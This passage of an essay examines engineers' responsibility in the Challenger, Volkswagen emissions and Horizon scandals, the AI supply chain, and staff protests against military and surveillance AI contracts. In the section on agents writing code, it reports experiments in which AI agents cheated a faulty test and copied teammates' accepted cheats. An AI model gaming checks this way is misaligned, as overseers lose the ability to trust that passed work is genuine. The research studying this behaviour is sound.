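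McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing while his colleagues in Utah talked. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told NASA to fly outside the limits of the motor's testing. He has said that he refused to sign the recommendation. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that another Thiokol manager, Joe Kilminster, normally signed these documents. Kilminster signed this one. Whichever account is right, McDonald could not stop the recommendation while a colleague was willing to sign it.

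Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The launch director and three other senior NASA officials told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### Mistake or misconduct?

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts that she first took Challenger for a case of organisational misconduct. She changed her mind after working through NASA's records, which run to more than 122,000 pages. Some of the apparent rule-breaking had followed the rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed record that a problem had received an extra review, but the commission had thought it meant Mulloy was ignoring the constraint.

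She calls the pattern she found the normalization of deviance. Engineers first treated damage as a warning. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable and set a limit. When the next flight came back safely, the limit became a precedent, and slightly worse damage looked like a small step beyond what they had already accepted. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and both regarded the pressure to save money and keep to the schedule as a normal part of engineering.

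Vaughan attributes the failure to intervene to structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides work and passes on information can hide how serious a problem is, even if no individual hides it. Before each flight, engineers argued for a day over thick packs of charts, but by the last review the material had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. The commission's evidence supports her explanation. An 18-page briefing in February 1985 included a warning that cold made leaks more likely, but the version that reached NASA's top review was a single page with no mention of temperature.

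The philosopher Robert Allinson attacks this account in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), a review of her 1996 book. He objects that the word "mistake" suggests a harmless slip and hides the choices people made. NASA chose the lowest-ranked design, cut spending on safety tests and did not tell the astronauts about the engineers' warnings. He argues that following the reporting rules did not excuse the middle managers, since an emergency can require someone to break those rules. He also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, on the supposed safety margin. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has a faulty design, not a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

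Vaughan is persuasive about the years before the launch, when the engineers who later objected were signing off on the same damage as everyone else. She is less persuasive about the warnings, because she treats Boisjoly's talk of catastrophe as routine NASA vocabulary, but in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which is not formulaic. Allinson is right about the night before the launch. Lund had a clear recommendation from his own engineers and dropped it because a customer was displeased, and he can be blamed for that even if it was a mistake.

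### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's engineers began deliberately breaking the law because they couldn't meet an emissions target. In 2006 the company was developing a diesel engine for the United States, which had much stricter limits than Europe on nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. According to US prosecutors, as summarised in JURIST's *Volkswagen engineer pleads guilty in emissions scandal* (2016), James Liang and his colleagues could not design an engine that met the American standards. More precisely, they could not do it at a price and durability the company would accept. Running the pollution controls fully all the time would have worn out the exhaust filter too soon.

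Volkswagen engineers wrote software that ran the emissions controls fully only during a test. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The software detected a test by comparing the car's speed, running time and air pressure with that pattern, and later versions also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. On the road, the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VW engineer from California pleads guilty to conspiracy in emissions scandal* (2016). The engineers adapted the idea from Audi, another company in the Volkswagen group, where the code was called the "acoustic function".

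According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 guilty plea, an engineer objected to the software in autumn 2006 with a supervisor's support, and the matter reached a senior manager. At a meeting, the manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. Staff also learn from such an instruction what their employer considers normal, which is how organisational moral disengagement takes hold.

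In 2012 some of the cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that the defeat device was misidentifying ordinary driving as a test and wearing out the exhaust system. By then they were treating the device like any other part that needed maintenance, and they added the steering-wheel check so that it would detect tests more accurately. Volkswagen installed the check in older cars too, and told customers that the update was an improvement.

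Liang had worked for Volkswagen since 1983. He admitted helping to develop the device and taking part in meetings where the company misled American officials. "I knew that Volkswagen did not disclose the defeat device to U.S. regulators," he said in court, according to IBTimes UK's *Volkswagen engineer James Liang pleads guilty in US emission standards scandal*. In 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison for what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* describes as a nearly ten-year conspiracy. Liang could not have stopped the project alone, but he knew about the deception and could have refused to meet the regulators, and nothing suggests that refusing would have risked more than his career.

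In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, and the former head of drive electronics received two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. All four could still appeal.

### Bosch and IAV

Bosch supplied the engine-control computer and its basic software. German newspapers reported in September 2015 that Bosch had warned Volkswagen in writing in 2007 that the test-recognition functions were for internal testing only and would be illegal in cars on the road. If the reports are accurate, the letter did more to protect Bosch legally than to protect the public from the exhaust, because Bosch kept supplying the parts. The letter would also make it hard for Bosch to claim that it had no idea the functions might be used illegally.

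Bosch agreed in 2017 to pay $327.5 million to American car owners and dealers, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it €90 million for negligent supervision, including €88 million to take away its profit. The prosecutors concluded that the carmakers' staff had taken the initiative.

IAV, a Berlin engineering contractor half-owned by Volkswagen, was more deeply involved, and its engineers helped write the defeat device. By 2008 one of its managers knew what the software was for, told the staff to continue, and had Volkswagen's requests about it sent through him. IAV pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $35 million fine. Its junior programmers may have understood less than the manager did, since someone can write code that detects a pattern of speeds without being told why. But a programmer should ask why a function switches off pollution controls whenever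 the driver steers.

### Horizon

Fujitsu's Horizon system recorded sales and cash in British post offices from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. It also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*.

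Some of the shortfalls came from software faults. One fault could stop a counter from receiving updates, so that it recorded the same transfer of money twice. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, from Fujitsu's support team, noted internally that this problem had "been around for years" and was affecting several branches most weeks. That December she gave evidence for the Post Office against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall of about £25,000. She had found no sign of a fault in his accounts. Castleton lost, had to pay £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt.

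Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, sometimes in a way that made the change look like the sub-postmaster's own. The Post Office denied this for years. Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, described it publicly in 2015 and later in court. A Fujitsu witness there first disputed much of his account, then had to accept it. Remote repairs are common in computing, and most of these were probably honest attempts to fix errors. But if anyone else could alter the accounts, a missing sum did not prove that the sub-postmaster had taken it.

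The engineer Gareth Jenkins gave evidence in several prosecutions, including that of Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Shortly before her trial, Jenkins had written a note on a newly discovered fault that could make branch accounts wrong. The fault was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it could not have caused her losses, but knowing about it would have helped her lawyers challenge the claim that the system was reliable. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about and could not be its expert witness again. The Post Office did not tell the people who had already been convicted. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood an expert witness's duties.

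From 2000, English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Like Thiokol's engineers, the sub-postmasters had to prove that a system was faulty, but they had no access to the fault records, which Fujitsu held. BTW Media observes in *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* that Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence for the prosecutions, although it did not bring them.

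Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He blamed "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals at the Post Office and Fujitsu and by both institutions, as TechMarketView (2025) quotes him. He could not rule out a "real possibility" that the scandal had led 13 people to kill themselves, according to Computer Weekly. He had not finished the other five volumes by July 2026, so he has yet to publish detailed findings on what particular Fujitsu engineers knew. The Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026) found that Fujitsu had contributed nothing to compensation by March 2026, when the total cost was about £2 billion. In June the committee urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

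### Measurement by somebody else

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to test diesel cars in the United States, expecting good results that it could present as an example to Europe. They put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment did not explain the results.

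The researchers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen gave false explanations for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after California's regulator had repeated the tests and American officials had refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The confession required both the researchers' measurement, which the company could not control, and regulators who could stop it from selling cars. Volkswagen stopped selling the cars with the cheating software, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure, which makes this type of software much harder to use.

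The sub-postmasters had to go to court to get that kind of access. Forensic accountants hired by the Post Office began finding problems in 2013, but the Post Office ended their work in 2015. More than 500 sub-postmasters then sued, and the judge made Fujitsu's fault records available to independent experts. In December 2019 he ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Courts began quashing convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. In June 2026 the Post Office was still using Horizon and had not yet signed part of the contract for a replacement, as Computer Weekly reported in *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

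Nobody outside NASA and its contractors checked the O-rings before seven people died. NASA then stopped flying for 32 months and redesigned the joint, which never failed again. The habit of accepting damage was harder to fix. Foam had been breaking off shuttle fuel tanks for years when a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's earlier book prescient.

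The internal objections failed for different reasons. Thiokol's engineers took theirs to managers who were afraid of displeasing NASA, and Volkswagen's engineer reached a manager who wanted the cheating to continue. Fujitsu's engineers recorded faults where the accused subpostmasters could not see them. Better reporting channels might have got the O-ring warnings to the launch director, who said he would have stopped the launch. They would have done little at Volkswagen, where the warning had already reached someone who could act on it.

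## How AI developers and suppliers see their part, from 2018

Unlike the engineers who wrote Volkswagen's cheating software, who knew it was going into cars, an engineer who improves an image-recognition model may not know whether it will end up in a tractor, a hospital scanner or a police camera. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, report that by 2018 people working in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, no longer expected to build a system from scratch. They started from free tools and ready-trained models and worked on one part of the supply chain.

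### From the chip maker to the ministry

Suppose an interior ministry wants to identify everyone who attended a banned demonstration. It has footage from street cameras and a database of identity photographs, but few programmers, so it hires an integrator. The integrator takes some free video-processing code, adapts a recognition model that it has bought, and pays a contractor to label sample footage. It runs everything on rented computers full of another company's chips. (With a drone in place of the street cameras and an army in place of the ministry, nearly the same chain could produce a targeting system.)

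| Who | What they can know | What they can stop | What they could most easily say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who bought the chips, but seldom what a reseller's customer does with them | Future sales | "We sell to everybody." |
| Cloud provider | The customer's name and bill, but perhaps not what the footage shows | The service, on any day | "We don't look at customers' data." |
| Data labellers | What the footage shows, but often not who wants it | Almost nothing | "I only draw the boxes." |
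| Model developer | What the model can do, and something about its use if it runs on the developer's own servers | Access to those servers, but not to copies that customers have downloaded | "It's a general-purpose model." |
| Open-source maintainers | Whatever users reveal in questions and error reports | Their own help, but not the use of their code | "Anyone can use it for anything." |
| Integrator | The customer, the cameras, the database and what counts as a match | The design and the delivery | "The client decides how to use it." |
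| Ministry | The purpose, and what happens to the people it identifies | Everything | "The software only gives us leads." |

Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers who made arguments much like those of the model developer, the maintainers and the integrator. The other four arguments are only guesses at what people in those positions would find easiest to say.

The labellers may be the only people upstream of the integrator who look at the demonstrators' faces, and they have the least power. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed software engineers about their ethical concerns, and one described contractors having to label hundreds of thousands of clips from home security cameras. A labeller who objects to such footage can stop working on it, but the contractor can quickly hire a replacement.

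The cloud provider, by contrast, may know little about the footage, but it has a continuing hold over the customer, as Dehomag had over the users of its leased punch-card machines. That hold is weaker if the integrator can quickly move to another provider. Only the integrator and the ministry have both detailed knowledge and the power to stop the project, but an integrator that depends on government contracts may be the firm in the chain least likely to refuse one.

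### Somebody else's job

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, including employees of eight companies, researchers at three universities and contributors to six open-source projects. The companies ranged from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. (Nafus worked for the chip maker Intel.) The interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they thought somebody else should deal with it, nearly always a person before or after them in the supply chain.

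The people furthest upstream described their work in the most general terms. A university researcher who had found a new way to tune machine-learning models could think of no misuse that would concern him, beyond those common to all machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said.

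An engineer in the middle of the supply chain had built translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He would not take full responsibility for the underlying software because it belonged to an open-source project, and he expected the client who offered the service to deal with any biased translations. Widder and Nafus thought he sincerely regarded this division of responsibility as a matter of fact.

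Further downstream, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients knew who his customers were, and his firm vetted them. But he was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Here too, responsibility had shifted to someone else, in this case to colleagues at the same firm.

Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, which means dividing a system into parts that people can build without knowing how the other parts work. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because nobody can keep every detail of a large program in mind. This becomes a problem when they treat customers, and the people their customers use the software on, as another part that someone else looks after.

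Growth was another reason for not knowing what customers did. One interviewee knew all of his project's clients and believed that none of them did anything harmful, but he expected to lose track once there were 10,000. Others said that raising ethical questions would drive customers away. A firm decides for itself whether to grow that fast, and although it cannot know 10,000 customers personally, it could still closely examine the few dozen that are police forces or armies.

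Outside the office, the interviewees were less detached. One man who worked on a general-purpose framework found it hard when people asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones, because he couldn't say it was untrue. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what.

The only woman in the study came closest to stopping a project herself. Her team used computer vision to automate quality control, and a prospective client asked it to track garment workers' movements, which the client called "object tracking". The client's videos showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she saw that the system would record anyone who took a break as doing nothing. Nobody on her team wanted the job, so they kept putting other work ahead of it until the client went away.

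Prüfer could have done roughly the same to the SS, and she mentioned no harm to her team from doing it. But because the refusal was silent, the employer never had to decide whether it approved of such work, so it could accept the next client who asked. Nobody knows whether this client found another supplier. The outcome may also have depended on luck, since Widder and Nafus think she was possibly the only person who looked at the videos.

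Executives made the larger interventions. One engineer learned from a company announcement that his managers had cancelled two of his team's big contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with them but wished he had been able to take part. Elsewhere in the supply chain, a team removed parts of its own software to make it harder for customers to turn face detection, which finds faces in an image, into face recognition, which identifies whose they are. A skilled customer could get around this, but it would take time.

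Widder and Nafus suggest that companies pass documents about a model's flaws along the supply chain and let each new user add to them, or that customers question their suppliers more closely. Their interviews give some reason to doubt the first idea, because engineers considered such paperwork a chore and some teams gave it to temporary contractors, who were unlikely to know the answers.

### Parts that don't come apart

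The engineers' belief that modules are separate is also technically doubtful. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI components mix more like the ingredients of a soup than like Lego bricks. When a company buys a model and trains it further on its own data, nobody can easily tell which behaviours came from the original model and which from the new data.

They represent the chain as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from each one to whatever someone makes from it. A company generally knows the components it uses directly and may know what went into those. If it can see *m* steps back, it cannot see interactions between components more than *m* steps away. For example, it might buy a model from one supplier and a dataset from another without realising that both derive from the same older data. The combined system could be overconfident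 about cases that appeared in both, and the company would not know to check.

Information also deteriorates as it passes down the supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool whose developer had to explain each recommendation but could not properly examine its suppliers' models. The developer had to combine the suppliers' explanations into its own, which became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider. A police officer who asks why the ministry's system matched a particular face could also get an unfaithful explanation.

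An upstream engineer can no longer say that the model's later behaviour has nothing to do with the original design, because some design choices persist and a customer may be unable to undo them. But the engineer can say, more convincingly than before, that nobody could have predicted a specific failure. That is a good excuse for an accidental mismatch, but not for a system that does exactly what the customer ordered.

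*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to harm into the four kinds in its title. It applies them to a health-care system in three imagined markets, which differ in how far companies have combined, and argues that a person's position and power affect which remedy is likely. A hospital can threaten to cancel its contract, but a demonstrator whom the ministry has identified has no contract with any of the suppliers, and the only body that could hear an appeal may be the one making the arrests. Only prevention is likely to help that person much, and it has to come from further up the supply chain.

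### The deepfake project

Open-source maintainers have usually given up control over how their software is used before any misuse begins. The standard definition of open-source software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use. LeadDev quotes the Initiative's explanation: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people who developed, supported or used a free program for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's likeness with another's. The researchers cite a 2019 count in which 96 per cent of online deepfakes were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project's leaders publicly opposed this use, but said that their licence, which they had chosen themselves, left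 them unable to prevent it.

The leaders had considered a filter to block pornography but decided that anyone could delete it from the code. They also feared, reasonably, that users would move to a copy of the program with no filter and no moderators. But another participant pointed out that most people who want to make such videos have little interest in how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them. Someone too lazy or unskilled to remove a filter can do a lot of damage when there isn't one, and I would be surprised if skilled programmers made up most of the culprits.

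Participants also used the replaceability argument, saying that if they shut down the project, people would switch to one of its competitors. One compared blaming the developers to blaming the makers of an artist's paint and canvas. But the project also gave its users technical help, which paint makers don't usually do, and withholding that help turned out to be the leaders' best means of control. Because the program was hard to use without advice, they refused to advise anyone who wanted to make pornography and banned people who asked.

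This probably stopped some beginners, but it also taught the others not to mention what they were making. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the program's crash reports. He could have banned those users, but he tried not to read the details, because the reports helped him improve the software.

Pressure from other companies had some effect on the leaders. Google removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted the code, put it behind a login page. One leader said the project published its ethical statement in response. By his account, a rival project that linked directly to a pornographic site had not faced the same restrictions, so anyone who disliked the new rules could use that project instead.

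### What engineers did about their concerns

The 2023 survey by Widder and colleagues covered 115 people, 21 of whom also gave interviews. Military uses were the most common concern, with 17 mentions, followed by privacy with 14, advertising with 13 and surveillance with 11. The researchers had asked for people with ethical concerns, so the survey can't show how common such concerns are, but it is much better evidence of what happens when someone raises one.

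Engineers who raised concerns had the most success when the problem was a mistake that their employer also wanted to fix. One reported an error in software that simulated construction cranes, and the firm investigated at once. On another job, the same engineer found that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some homeowners insurance. He proposed adding a third answer, "check further", for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An interviewee at a payday lender never raised his objection to the business, because doing so would have amounted to asking the founders to close it.

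Some changed projects by hiding their real concerns. One researcher, worried about software that identifies people from their faces, told his managers that the team was too small for such a difficult project. They agreed to work instead on software that checks whether two pictures show the same person, which is easier to build and less useful for picking strangers out of a crowd.

The effect of leaving depended on how hard the engineer was to replace. One respondent refused a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had accepted it and done the work badly. Another was the only capable software developer on his project and thought the project had probably ended after he left. In a third case, the client cancelled after a contractor resigned.

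None of these people feared prison, but refusing could still hurt them. Engineers on American work visas may have to find a new job quickly or leave the country. One interviewee's director told him that his career in the aid sector was practically over. Another engineer was so distressed by his work that he vomited in the car park. In IT Brew (2026), the software founder Andrew Duca says that developers are now more afraid of not finding another job, and that high pay keeps many of them quiet. Engineers who might be deported deserve more sympathy than those who choose to stay for a million-dollar salary.

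For *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in 2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The researchers also asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by building a security feature that someone could use to watch citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would build it, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or raise it with someone senior.

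The sample was not representative, and many decent people would build a security feature that somebody might misuse, so the 74 per cent figure does not measure how many engineers would knowingly help a persecutor. It still shows that a manager has little to fear from scattered refusals. If engineers decided independently at that rate, a manager who asked four of them would be refused by all four only about once in 220 times.

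Selling and Strimling (2026) report in *Shaping AI from within* that AI developers' values differ significantly from the general public's. This is a reason for caution about giving engineers more say over what their companies build, since it would not be the same as giving the public more control.

### People as objects

Academic research is even further upstream, and some of it still reaches surveillance companies. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied this in *Nature* in 2025, analysing more than 19,000 computer-vision papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In a random sample of 100 documents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, Nature Asia reports.

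The number of papers linked to later patents for surveillance technology rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to LatestLY. Computer vision as a whole also grew enormously in those decades, so the increase alone does not show that researchers turned towards surveillance.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition and reached a much lower figure. It counted papers on tasks such as facial recognition and found that they made up less than 10 per cent of computer-vision research between 2015 and 2019. The two results are compatible. A method that helps a driverless car avoid pedestrians extracts data about people and might later be useful to a police force, but it would be odd to call its inventor a surveillance researcher. Neither figure measures how many researchers intended their work to be used for surveillance.

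Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers often call people "objects". In this field an object is anything a program can pick out of an image, including a car, a dog or a child, and most researchers who use the word are probably not trying to hide anything. The word can still work as a euphemism. The client who wanted to monitor garment workers already had a harmless name available for the project, because "object tracking" was a standard technical term.

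### When agents write the code

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so engineers do less of the work that might make them uneasy. The woman on the garment project objected after watching the videos. If an agent had sorted them for her, she might have seen only an accuracy figure. Agents can also leave detailed logs of who asked for what, which would help a later investigator if the company keeps the logs and someone can make it hand them over.

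It also matters whether the agents themselves would refuse. Köbis and colleagues had already found that language models were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how such behaviour spreads in a group, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem.

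Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, and when it contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent of those who saw it also cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. At that stage, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. After the system had accepted it, most agents ignored a warning. The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

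No people took part in the experiments, so they do not show that engineers pick up dishonesty from colleagues at similar rates or for the same reasons. There is some resemblance, since Thiokol's engineers also treated whatever had passed before as acceptable, and Vaid compares the agents' behaviour with research on how people follow a group. But an agent has no salary or visa to lose. As Vaid acknowledges, it may copy a cheat partly because the record contains a method that works when every honest solution fails.

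The task was also harmless to outsiders. None of the agents had to help build a system for persecuting people, so the experiments don't show whether they would have refused, or whether one agent's refusal would have encouraged the others to refuse.

If a few models write most of the world's software, the companies that train them will have a power no individual engineer ever had. A company could train its model to refuse work for a secret police force, and every customer would lose that help at once. Customers could still switch to a model that would do the work, including one they had already downloaded. A model may also be given only one module at a time. An agent asked for a better noise filter is even less likely than a human engineer to overhear what the filter is for.

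### How far the history applies

People in AI firms learn what their products are used for during routine work, much as people at Topf did. Topf's head of purchasing could read about the "gas cellar" in a memo, and the deepfake developer found out about pornography from error reports. Neither man's job required him to do anything about it.

Technical pride can narrow people's attention in a similar way. Widder and Nafus interviewed a military researcher who worried about mathematical bias inside weapons but was less concerned about how his customers chose whom to aim them at. Fritz Sander's letter about a faster oven shows a far more terrible form of the same narrowness. The euphemisms are less alike, because the SS used "cellar 1" as a cover name for a gas chamber, while computer scientists adopted "object" for convenience.

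The biggest difference is that Prüfer designed the Birkenau ovens for one customer and one purpose, while a general vision model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. Its developers are more like a maker of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in both ink and mustard gas. The comparison with Prüfer is fairer further down the supply chain, where an integrator's engineer connects the ministry's cameras to its identity photographs and tests whether the system finds the right demonstrators. That engineer is building something for a known customer with a known purpose.

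The harm is also usually less certain. Prüfer stood in the crematorium and watched, but an AI engineer may only suspect what a customer will do, and may never learn whether the suspicion was right. Many of the customers are police forces and armies that answer to courts and elected governments, and working for them is very different from working for the SS. Lawfulness is a limited defence, though, because South Africa's pass laws were lawful too.

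Today's engineers are also much freer to leave than Topf's staff were, even allowing for visas and mortgages. Heinrich Messing, who installed the ventilation at Birkenau, was a former political prisoner surrounded by the SS. An engineer who learns that a ministry is using a product to hunt demonstrators, and who could find another job within a few months, has a far weaker excuse than Messing did for staying on the project.

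## Staff protests and contract terms in military and surveillance AI, from 2018

In early 2018 many Google engineers learned from news reports that their employer was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software searched the footage for 38 kinds of object, such as vehicles and people, and marked them for an analyst to check. Google called this use "non-offensive" and stressed that a human reviewed the results. But the analysts were partly looking for targets, so the software could help the military bomb them sooner.

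About 4,000 employees signed an open letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" (quoted in In These Times, *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). About a dozen people resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A few days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

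Google stopped supplying Maven only when its contract ran out in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find replacements. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took a leading role. In 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven's software to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The protest passed the first test of a safeguard but failed the third, because other suppliers replaced Google.

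The effect on Google itself lasted longer. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. A missing bid can rarely be traced to a protest, but Google gave this reason itself. By December 2022 it had accepted a share of the successor contract. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

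### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said Nimbus is not aimed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Critics reply that the Israeli armed forces and arms makers can use the same services. Staff objections grew after Israel's war in Gaza began in October 2023.

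In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted work. The organisers said some of the 50 had only been watching.

The protest failed the first test because the contract continued. Even a sympathetic manager might have had little room to act. In 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from suspending service to any part of the Israeli government, even one that broke their standard terms of use. If the report is right, the companies gave up their best means of control when they signed, three years before the sit-ins.

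### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Hossam Nasr, an engineer on Microsoft's cloud service Azure, learned that the Israeli military was using it and helped start a staff campaign, No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. He told In These Times that Microsoft dismissed him by telephone the next day. More protests and dismissals followed. In May 2025 Microsoft said that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

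That August the *Guardian* and two Israeli news organisations, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had cut off some of the storage and AI services. "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians," he wrote. He said the investigators had looked at Microsoft's business records rather than the customer's data.

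Almost a year of staff protest had not changed the supply, and the withdrawal came seven weeks after the newspaper story, so the story was probably the immediate cause. Microsoft's terms of use already banned mass surveillance of civilians. This gave managers a reason to act without taking a side on the war, but the ban had no effect until somebody produced evidence of the surveillance. Staff may also have mattered as sources, since the reporters had obtained leaked company documents and spoken to people at Microsoft. Microsoft refused the campaigners' demand to end all its work for the Israeli military.

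The withdrawal did little to help the people whose calls the unit had recorded. According to the *Guardian*, Unit 8200 moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August story, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit may therefore no longer have needed Microsoft's service when the company withdrew it.

### Anthropic's two limits

At Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, the refusal came from the chief executive rather than from protesting staff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence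 and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". (People in other countries got nothing from the first of these limits.)

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in place of its existing restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with information about Americans.

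On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and would not let any of them hold a veto. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later noted that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

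Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered Pentagon staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

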